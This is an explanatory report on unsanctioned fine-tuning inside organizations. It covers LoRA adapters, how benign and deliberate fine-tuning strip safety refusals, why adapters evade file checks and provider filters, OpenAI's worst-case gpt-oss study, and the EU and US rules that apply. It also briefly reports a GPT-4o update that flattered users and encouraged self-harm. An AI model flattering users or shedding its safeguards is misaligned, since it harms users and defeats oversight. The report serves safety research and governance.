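# Unsanctioned fine-tuning inside organizations and the limits of frontier safety controls

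## What unsanctioned fine-tuning is and which safeguards it affects

Unsanctioned fine-tuning is the retraining of an AI model inside an organization when the people responsible for AI safety there have neither approved nor recorded it. The term also covers running a model that somebody else modified, or using a small add-on file that modifies one. In a typical case, a claims team at an insurer might download a free language model, train it for an afternoon on two thousand old letters so that it drafts in the house style, and start using it the next morning. The team means no harm, but the model's developer has not tested the retrained version and cannot see the machine it runs on.

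No published study appears to have directly measured how often unsanctioned fine-tuning happens inside organizations, or what harm follows. The evidence has to come from related sources: laboratory experiments, studies of public model repositories, incident reports, surveys of *shadow AI* (AI systems used outside an organization's approved governance) and the older record of *shadow IT* (technology that staff use without their IT department's approval).

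### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called *weights*, or parameters. Most of them are arranged in grids called matrices. The model produces text by turning its input into numbers and passing them through one matrix after another. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights; Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts today's leading models at more than a trillion. A model's knowledge of tax law and its tendency to refuse to help with a nerve agent both come from the values of these weights, not from explicit rules written into them.

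Developers set the values in stages. In a long first stage, the model learns language and general knowledge from enormous amounts of text. *Safety training* then teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. To check the result, researchers send the model a list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. A model that answers 6 out of 200 has a *harmful compliance rate* of 3%. Papers often call this figure the attack success rate, although that name doesn't fit when nobody is attacking the model.

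*Fine-tuning* picks up where the developer stopped. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief, describes it as further training "on a smaller, tailored dataset". The data are usually pairs, such as a customer's complaint and the reply an experienced clerk wrote to it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as making the following quantity as large as possible, added up over every fragment of every answer:

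log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the next fragment of the desired answer, and P is the probability the model gives to that fragment after the prompt and the fragments before it. The training program repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the total. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for continuing to refuse requests it refused before fine-tuning. Whether those refusals survive depends on the data and the settings, and in experiments they have sometimes weakened even when every training example was harmless.

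Writing better instructions for a model or giving it documents to consult differs from fine-tuning because neither changes the model's weights. Instructions affect the model only while they are present.

Who can fine-tune a model depends on who holds the weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", but that term overstates what developers release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the release usually leaves out the training data and the training pipeline. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. Some providers let customers change a closed model through *hosted fine-tuning*, in which the customer uploads data, the provider runs the training, and the customer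 uses the resulting model without access to its weights.

A *derivative model* is a model made by modifying another, for example by fine-tuning it or merging it with a second model. Its *lineage* is the record, if anyone kept one, of which model it came from and what changes people made.

### How a 34-megabyte file changes a model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so the result is as big as the original. For GPT-3 that means 350 gigabytes for each customized version, and 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory while the training runs. Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, suspected that the *change* fine-tuning makes is far simpler than the model itself and would fit into far fewer numbers. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a correction to it:

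W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and only r columns, while A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the person doing the training picks, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts. One column of numbers multiplied by one row fills an entire grid. BA is the sum of r such grids, which is how two thin matrices can correct a very large one. B starts out as all zeros, so at the beginning of training the model behaves exactly as before, and from then on only A and B change. All these pairs together, saved as a file, are the *adapter*. (Hu and colleagues themselves kept that word for an older technique that inserts extra layers into the model; common usage has since moved.)

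A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an ordinary size in the smaller open-weight models, holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers. Together they hold 131,072, about 0.8% as many as the full matrix. With α at 32, the value Thinking Machines Lab uses, the factor α/r is 2.

Suppose the model has 32 layers and the adapter corrects four such matrices in each, or 128 in total. The complete adapter then contains 128 × 131,072 = 16,777,216 numbers, exactly as many as one of the matrices it corrects. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, it takes up about 34 megabytes. A model of this shape typically has seven or eight billion weights and takes up around 15 gigabytes.

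An adapter's size depends on its rank and on which matrices it corrects. The four matrices in the example belong to the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that relates words to one another. Thinking Machines Lab got better results by correcting the other matrices too. Its rank-256 adapter for every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 0.70 billion numbers, which take up 1.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At rank 16, it would be a little under 90 megabytes, still tiny compared with the model.

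Adapters work well despite their small size. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and fell behind only when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. A team with a few thousand examples should be well within that limit.

Such a file is easy to make because most of the memory used in full fine-tuning goes to tracking changes to every weight. LoRA cut the graphics memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Instructions are also public. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models, gives a recipe for the company's own training library and puts the compute at about 67% of what full fine-tuning takes. Copying the file is even easier. At 34 megabytes, it is about the size of a slide deck with many pictures, and it can be sent through a chat program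 or put on a shared drive without drawing attention.

This kind of fine-tuning is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the original model's files. If a company checks that the files of an approved open-weight model are still in place, the check will pass whether or not there is an adapter beside them. A single server can also keep many adapters in memory and apply a different one to each request, as Thinking Machines Lab notes, so it may in effect be running a dozen different models. Or the user can do the addition in the formula once and save the result. Hu and colleagues present this merging as a convenience, since the merged model runs as fast as the original, but it also leaves no separate adapter to find, only a model file of the usual size with slightly different numbers.

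### Three layers of safeguard

The safeguard in a model's weights is its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. A major advantage of this safeguard is that it is included in every copy of the weights, but fine-tuning directly changes the weights that produce it.

The operator of a model can run another layer of safeguards around it: filters that block harmful requests or answers, usage logs, rules about who may hold an account, and the power to close accounts. The provider of a closed model has all of these and can also withdraw a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to an earlier version in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, its own open-weight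 model. It could stop offering the download, but existing copies would keep working.

The remaining layer of safeguards is inside the organization that uses the model. It includes testing before use, approval by someone with the authority to refuse, and a *model inventory*, which lists the owner, origin, purpose and test results of each model the organization runs. Unsanctioned fine-tuning, by definition, skips this layer. The layer matters most for a model that a team has fine-tuned on its own machines, because nobody outside the organization can know that the model exists.

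The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* uses a similar division into model-based, scaffolding-based and procedural strategies. Its procedural strategies are mostly for the developer, such as audits before release, staged release and checks on who the customers are. It barely covers what happens inside the customer's organization. Its point about scaffolding is also relevant here. The institute says that users can trivially disable external safeguards, but that these remain useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse. The well-meaning claims team loses the filter without intending to, because the filter ran on the provider's servers and did not come with the download. Some developers publish filters alongside their open weights, but the team still has to install them.

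Developers rely on several layers of protection, a strategy that an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as defence-in-depth. It combines safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does limited damage. The strategy works best when the layers fail for separate reasons, which may not be the case with local fine-tuning. A single decision to train a model locally instead of requesting a hosted service can weaken the model's refusals, avoid the provider's filters and logs, and bypass the organization's own review. How often all three fail together in practice is unknown.

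Much the same problem affects the *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published policy on how it tests and safeguards its most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Tse and colleagues adapted an existing framework to open-weight models and found that many of its protocols assume the developer can still restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. Without those abilities, a developer can rely only on what it did before release.

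### Four situations

How much protection remains depends heavily on where the fine-tuning takes place. The table shows what happens to each of the three layers in four common situations, assuming the team has told nobody.

| Situation | In the weights | Around the model | In the organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model | Refusals present at the start; training may weaken them | Mostly intact: the provider can screen the data, log the job, filter requests and answers, and close the account | No test or approval, but a record of the job exists at the provider |
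| Open-weight model on rented cloud processors | Refusals present at the start; training may weaken them | The developer's filters and logs are absent; the cloud company knows the customer and the hours, and little about the model | No test or approval; invoices and cloud account logs may give the job away |
| Open-weight model on a workstation | Refusals present at the start; training may weaken them | Nothing, unless the user installs a filter | No test or approval; perhaps a download log or a software check on the device |
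| Downloaded adapter or derivative model | Unknown: a stranger has already changed the weights | Nothing from the original developer; the rest depends on where the model runs | No test or approval, and no training job to notice; lineage is whatever the uploader wrote down |

Hosted fine-tuning leaves the most evidence for an organization to find. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists commands that let a customer list its jobs, retrieve any one of them, read its events, and pause or cancel it, so a record exists even if no one in the company keeps one. But if an employee pays for the account with a personal card, the provider has the record and the employer can't see it.

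Stanford HAI argued in 2024 that hosted fine-tuning brings the risks of closed models close to those of open ones, because customers can weaken the refusals of both at similarly low cost. That seems right for safeguards trained into the weights but less convincing for the others, since a provider that runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers can still filter and log its inputs and outputs. OpenAI is also phasing out its hosted option. Its *Deprecations* page lists January 6, 2027 as the date when even active customers can no longer start new self-serve jobs.

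Rented processors are easy to confuse with hosted fine-tuning because the same large companies sell both. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider runs the training and knows that it is happening. When it rents out bare processors, the provider supplies the hardware and electricity, and the customer brings the model, data and software. The useful trace for an employer is probably the charge, which appears on an invoice unless the employee pays it personally.

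Fine-tuning on a workstation doesn't even leave an invoice, but the hardware limits the size of the model. The model in the worked example fits on one good graphics card, while a model with a trillion weights needs about two terabytes of memory at 16 bits, far more than any workstation has. Tse and colleagues conclude from such costs that misuse of the very largest open-weight models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors. They are referring to criminals and states, but an engineer at a firm with its own computing cluster is also well resourced, without being malicious. The models within reach are not weak, either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the proprietary frontier.

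The downloaded adapter is the most unusual of the four, since the organization does no training. The employee who loads one may not think of it as fine-tuning, but the weights in use are no longer the ones the developer released. The US telecommunications agency NTIA has warned that "offshoot" models can spread without the developer's knowledge. Its concern was deliberate harm, but the developer may be just as unaware of offshoots made for innocent purposes. The developer also cannot ensure that repairs reach these models. Tse and colleagues observe that a fix to an open-weight model helps only where downstream users choose to adopt it, and a derivative of the old version will keep the flaw until its maker or user updates it.

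### Approval and intent

Writers on open-weight models usually classify the risks by intent. Tse and colleagues, for example, distinguish misuse, in which someone removes the safeguards on purpose, from accidents, in which ordinary fine-tuning erodes them unintentionally. Inside an organization, it also matters whether anyone approved the work, which can't be inferred from the intent.

Some fine-tuning is approved but untested. The project has a sponsor, a budget and an entry in the inventory, but nobody has measured whether the model still refuses the requests it should. The model may be no safer than one fine-tuned without the organization's knowledge. Approval does leave a record of the model and a contact person, which makes it easier to test the model later.

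That record is also missing when fine-tuning is unapproved but well-meant, which is the main subject here. The people involved have respectable reasons and want a model that does their job better. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control as reasons organizations choose open-weight models, and a team inside an organization may well have the same reasons. Following a privacy rule can even lead a team to break another rule. For example, a team that may not send customer records to an outside provider can comply by training a model on its own machine, and end up with a model that no one has reviewed.

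An insider who maliciously fine-tunes a model to help with fraud or sabotage can use the same tools as well-meaning colleagues and leave the weights in a similar or worse state. The difference is that the malicious insider will then rename files and delete logs, which well-meaning colleagues mostly won't do. They may even present the model to their team. This affects which controls are worth having. The UK AI Security Institute says people can get around techniques for tracing a model's origins with some effort, which is a serious weakness against an attacker but much less of one against a claims team that has no reason to try.

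Some cases are hard to categorize. A security analyst whose model refuses to discuss malware may deliberately remove the refusals to do their job. This is technically the same act as an attacker's, but its purpose places it with the well-meant cases. It may be more dangerous than most of those, because removing the safeguards is the aim. If nobody in an organization is responsible for approving models, it seems more sensible to say that its staff have no control to evade than to call all their fine-tuning unsanctioned, as a literal reading of the definition would.

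## What laws, safety frameworks and provider rules cover

When the insurer's claims team retrains an open-weight model on its own machine, the AI rules of the European Union, California and New York generally don't require the model's developer, a cloud provider or a regulator to test the result. The team doesn't have to report it to anyone outside the company either, so an organization without its own approval process can't rely on these rules to ensure an outside check. More rules apply if the team uses a hosted service, or if the model begins to influence decisions that European law treats as high-risk.

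The documents behind these rules show who has a duty, but not how often employees fine-tune models without approval or how well anyone follows the rules.

### The developers' own frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies with frontier safety frameworks. In these frameworks, the companies make promises about their own models, and an insurer that downloads a model has made no such promise.

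OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses fine-tuning directly. It commits the company to assess any deployment that could plausibly reach a *High* or *Critical* level of capability not covered by an earlier safeguards report. A model has *High* capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and *Critical* capability if it creates a new kind of risk. Letting customers fine-tune a model, or releasing its weights, can require a new assessment if the old one no longer fits. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, its testers should also fine-tune the model to estimate what an attacker could get it to do.

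OpenAI makes these assessments when it opens a fine-tuning service or publishes weights, but it doesn't promise to repeat them each time a customer fine-tunes a model. A footnote covers only the individual fine-tuned models that OpenAI makes itself. If the parent model was below the High threshold, these models ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This seems sensible for dangerous knowledge, since a little extra training usually adds little of it, but it is less reassuring for refusals, which a little training can remove.

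When the framework came out, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). He was still glad overall to see the update. His criticism is correct for closed models but slightly overstated for open ones, whose tests still include fine-tuning. The framework may change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising it after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

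Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose July version was still current in December, does not discuss customers' fine-tuning or the release of weights. Under the policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and on some that it uses only internally. The policy does cover unauthorized changes to models by Anthropic's own staff. For AI systems that could automate AI research, it recommends that a developer make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use such changes to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for suspicious behavior by insiders and for training data that conflicts with its published principles. To find unsanctioned fine-tuning, a customer would need a modest version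 of these logs.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds further protections. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the April update an improvement but finds its governance section thin, because it still relies on internal judgment and provides limited accountability to outsiders. A framework organized by capability has no natural trigger for a change that makes a model refuse less but leaves it about as capable as before.

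Many plausible harms from a retrained office model would fall outside these policies even if the developer had done the retraining. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, has a lower bar that includes risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A claims model that reveals one customer's medical history to another would do real damage, but far less than either threshold.

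### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers know that fine-tuning can undo their precautions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model can fail if somebody adds it back during fine-tuning. OpenAI examined the problem in detail before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected to the usual practice of reporting how often the released version of a model refuses unsafe requests, since an attacker will modify the model. They instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, data on harmful tasks and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the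 ability to build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In one stage, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to nearly 0%. The model could still keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To raise the model's biological capability, the team trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data. For some of that data, another OpenAI model, o3, inserted errors into laboratory protocols, and gpt-oss learned to find them. On one set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the expert baseline. The altered version fell short of experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point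 higher than a non-refusing version of o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight model R1-0528 with web browsing.

Cybersecurity training on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions achieved little. The model's score on the professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model tested scored 0% unless it received hints. This was partly because the original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

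OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that, even after this training, gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

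The study is a serious attempt to deal with modification by strangers, and it sets an upper bound in advance on how capable a modified model could become. If OpenAI's own specialists couldn't bring the model to the High threshold with a large budget, a claims team with two thousand letters won't do so by accident. The bound doesn't cover how the model behaves in ordinary use. The study's findings on behavior are rather discouraging, since they show that training can remove nearly all refusals while the model stays as useful as before.

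The bound may also be less reliable for some companies than for others. Wallace and colleagues list the small size and limited coverage of their specialist data among the study's weaknesses, and note that fine-tuning for benign skills, such as general science, can also produce dangerous ones. A drug company or security firm might have better data on its own subject than OpenAI could collect. Nobody appears to have tested whether ordinary training on such data would push a model past the threshold.

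The comparison has also weakened over time. OpenAI plans to remove o3, the model the study used as its reference point, from its API on December 11, 2026. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach High capability. They also worried that a series of releases could reach it through small improvements, none of which would look like a big step.

### Hosted fine-tuning and its closure

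A provider of hosted fine-tuning can inspect both the training data and the finished model. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 to fine-tuning in 2023, it said it passed training data through its moderation filter and a checker based on GPT-4. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service has described a scan of the data before training and a test of the finished model, in simulated harmful conversations, before the customer can deploy it. Bad results at either stage can stop the job. The claims team's workstation has no test of the finished model. Microsoft's test, however, looks for content such as violence, hate and self-harm, so it wouldn't establish whether a model would reveal one policyholder's details to another.

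This form of oversight is shrinking at OpenAI. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told customers that organizations that had never run fine-tuning could no longer start. From July 2, it also excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining active customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer quoted an email that describes this as "winding down" the fine-tuning interface and platform.

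Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. This has already happened for some models. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini. It also scheduled its Evals platform, which customers could use to test models, to close on November 30, and directed them to Promptfoo, a separate tool.

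Microsoft has presented itself as the alternative to OpenAI. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data across by March 31. Existing customers could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and run the fine-tuned versions until March 31, 2027. For the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, Microsoft planned to offer training until the base model retires and to keep fine-tuned versions running for another year. In 2025, Google was also selling hosted fine-tuning for its Gemini models, and Amazon for its Nova models and some from other developers.

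OpenAI's closure may push customization onto machines that no provider can monitor, but no published figures show where the customers have gone. Some will probably find that a newer model with good instructions meets their needs without fine-tuning, and OpenAI's recommended replacements are newer base models. Others can move to another host. The customers who matter here are those who turn to open-weight models on their own hardware or on rented processors, because they lose the provider's data scan, its test and its record of the job.

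The closure may affect only a modest number of customers. In its post, Microsoft refers to "hundreds of customers" using fine-tuned versions of gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini on its service, which isn't many for a company of its size. The closure could still affect choices inside a firm, because an engineer who wants a customized model next spring will have one fewer supervised option, while the unsupervised ones will be as easy to use as before.

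### Europe's threshold for modifiers

The EU's AI Act is unusual in explicitly covering people who change somebody else's model. It requires the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, a category that includes most large language models, to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it for dangerous behavior and report serious incidents.

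Somebody who fine-tunes a model can also become a provider. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set an indicative threshold of more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so they don't have to document the original training.

A worked example shows how far ordinary fine-tuning is from that line. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in training as six times the number of weights times the number of *tokens*, the fragments of text on which the model trains. Suppose the claims team's 2,000 letters contain about 500 tokens each, and the training program goes through them ten times. That makes 10 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, the team needs

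6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model of this size on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

One third of that is 2.4 × 10²³, or 500,000 times what the team used. To cross the threshold, the team would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, the equivalent of ten billion letters.

Someone who modifies a model often can't find out how much computing power was used to train the original. In that case, the Commission's guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, which is one third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is about 70,000 times the team's total.

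Computing power is a reasonable proxy for whether somebody has made what amounts to a new model, and using it spares small firms a great deal of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of whether the model is still safe. The calculation would be the same whether the ten million tokens were insurance letters or instructions for fraud. A company that exceeded the threshold might still have no obligations if it kept the model to itself. According to the Act's preamble, a provider's use of its own model for purely internal processes should not count as placing it on the market, provided that the processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

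The Act's separate rules for high-risk *systems* depend on what a system is used for and have no computing threshold. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it gives a general-purpose system one of these uses or substantially modifies a system already in the high-risk category. It must then manage the risks, document the system, arrange for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment.

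Drafting claims letters is not on the list. But if a colleague in the life insurance department borrowed the adapter and trained it further to suggest premiums, the insurer could have a provider's duties for the resulting system. The law would cover the model in principle, but the compliance staff who are supposed to assess it wouldn't know it existed.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

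### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to companies that train foundation models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning by the developer counts toward that total, but a customer who fine-tunes the model with a few extra operations doesn't become a frontier developer. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, likewise says that a business that only uses or buys tools based on frontier models has no direct duty under the law. The National Law Review advises companies to keep checking whether they meet the definitions, which it expects to expand over time.

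According to Secure Privacy, the law requires every frontier developer, whatever its size, to release a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially changed model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the developer is the one that must report a modified model, and it has no way to learn about a modification made on the insurer's workstation.

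An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have dealt with this differently by requiring developers of the largest models to take reasonable care over derivatives as well, including copies that other people had lightly fine-tuned. That would have made developers responsible for the modified copies, but would not necessarily have given them a way to find those copies. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened the working group whose advice preceded the present law, according to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

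New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach as SB 53. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. It does not cover an ordinary company that adapts a model for its staff.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since asked governments to require model developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This cybersecurity proposal wouldn't require anyone to test a fine-tuned model, but it would apply to organizations like the insurer, which the state laws on frontier models don't cover. Some industries already have their own rules. Bank supervisors, for example, have long expected banks to keep model inventories.

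### Is it a blind spot?

The term "blind spot" fits best when a team trains an open-weight model locally. The law usually doesn't apply to the new version until someone gives it a high-risk purpose, and no outside company is in a position to fill that gap. Even in that case, part of what is missing was never meant to be there, because developers wrote their frameworks for catastrophes and laws on frontier developers aren't meant to govern office software. The term fits other cases much less well. Developers have clearly thought about modification, as the gpt-oss study shows, and a company that hosts fine-tuning can see every job it runs.

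There is also a good argument that the gap hardly matters, because fine-tuning inside companies adds almost nothing to a risk that already exists. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, and Wallace and colleagues point to "uncensored" versions that others have already published. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, by several months according to the Singapore Consensus. On this view, a criminal would gain nothing from an insurer's retrained copy that a free download wouldn't provide.

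The argument seems largely right for biological weapons and similar dangers, but it is much weaker for harms that depend on where the model is deployed. A stranger's modified model has no access to the insurer's files, whereas the claims team's model may be able to read medical records, write to customers and perhaps approve small payments. If that model has become more likely to follow a bad instruction, the insurer's own customers are at risk, even if the model is a few months behind the frontier, because disclosing the wrong file takes little capability.

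The company may also be relying on tests of a different model. Its security staff might have approved the model after reading the developer's safety results or running their own tests on the original download. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and they note that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those for the released version, although the two have similar capabilities. A team that fine-tunes the released version makes it differ further from what was tested, usually without measuring by how much.

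This reply shows how harm could happen but doesn't show that it has. It also depends on the premise that fine-tuning weakens the model's safeguards, because an unmodified model with the same access could disclose the same files. The extra risk from fine-tuning depends on how much it weakens those safeguards.

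## Experiments on how fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Researchers have observed this in many experiments since 2023, but they disagree about the size of the effect. In two recent studies, researchers fine-tuned small models on problems from the same collection of school mathematics. One model then answered 66% of the harmful requests in its test, and the other answered 3%.

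These laboratory experiments used public datasets and mostly models with one to eight billion parameters. None involved employees who trained a model without approval. They show how fine-tuning can affect a model's refusals, but the results apply to the insurer's claims team only as far as its model, data and settings resemble those in the experiments.

### The 2023 experiments

Most later work starts from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models that are now obsolete. These were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's hosted service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. For Llama-2 they also used LLaVA-Instruct, which includes images. Each model went through the data once, and GPT-4 then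 judged its answers to a list of harmful requests.

| Model | Training data | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model has several starting rates because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

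After fine-tuning, both models complied more consistently with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds of harmful requests. Of these, fraud is the obvious concern for an insurer.

The settings of the training program also mattered. At each step, the program adjusts the weights θ by a rule that in its simplest form is

θ ← θ − ηg

where g is the slope of the error, averaged over a batch of examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended values for Llama-2, a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128 examples. When they raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and made the batches smaller, harmful compliance generally rose further. They called such training "reckless", but the table shows that training by the official recipe also did damage.

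People who want to remove a model's safeguards on purpose can do so with much less data than this.

### Math, telecom and audio

Alpaca and Dolly cover many kinds of tasks, whereas a company usually fine-tunes a model for one job. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested three such jobs. They started with the base version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta had not safety-trained, and gave it their own safety training on 5,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and 5,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. Then they trained LoRA adapters on 5,000 math problems, 5,000 sentences from movie reviews to label as positive or negative, and 10,000 Python programming tasks.

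They tested each fine-tuned model on three lists of harmful requests. On average, the math model answered 66.0% of them, although nothing in its math problems was dangerous. The programming model answered 46.4% and the movie-review model 6.2%. The difference between these rates is as striking as the highest figure, since all three models started from the same model and used the same settings.

The format of the answers may be part of the reason. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence that training on lists, tables and equations shifts a model's weights in directions similar to training on harmful examples. Because telecommunications data is full of all three formats, they suspected it would be risky. To check, they fine-tuned three open-weight models on datasets of 600,000, 8,000 and 80 telecom questions, setting aside a fifth of each dataset for testing.

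On DirectHarm, a general list of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful compliance rose from 5.0% to 36.7% with the largest dataset, 12.3% with the medium one and 12.9% with the smallest. The newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 11.3% to 27.0%, 18.2% and 17.5%, respectively. The smallest dataset is the most worrying for a company because it held only 64 examples, excluding the test questions, and a claims team with 2,000 letters has far more. With batches of 32 and five passes through the data, the program would have adjusted the weights about ten times.

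Djuhera and colleagues also collected 125 harmful requests about telecom networks, on subjects from radio equipment to customers' privacy. Llama-2 answered 2.3% of these before fine-tuning and 28.0% after fine-tuning on the largest dataset. Its accuracy on ordinary telecom questions rose from 29.0% to 38.7% in the same run, so checking only its telecom accuracy would have missed the decline in safety.

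Models that take speech as input have the same problem. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three of them, mainly on spoken factual questions. They picked the questions at random in some runs, and in others picked ones that were close to harmful requests in a model's internal representation, even though a person would see no connection. One of these was about when the polio vaccine was developed.

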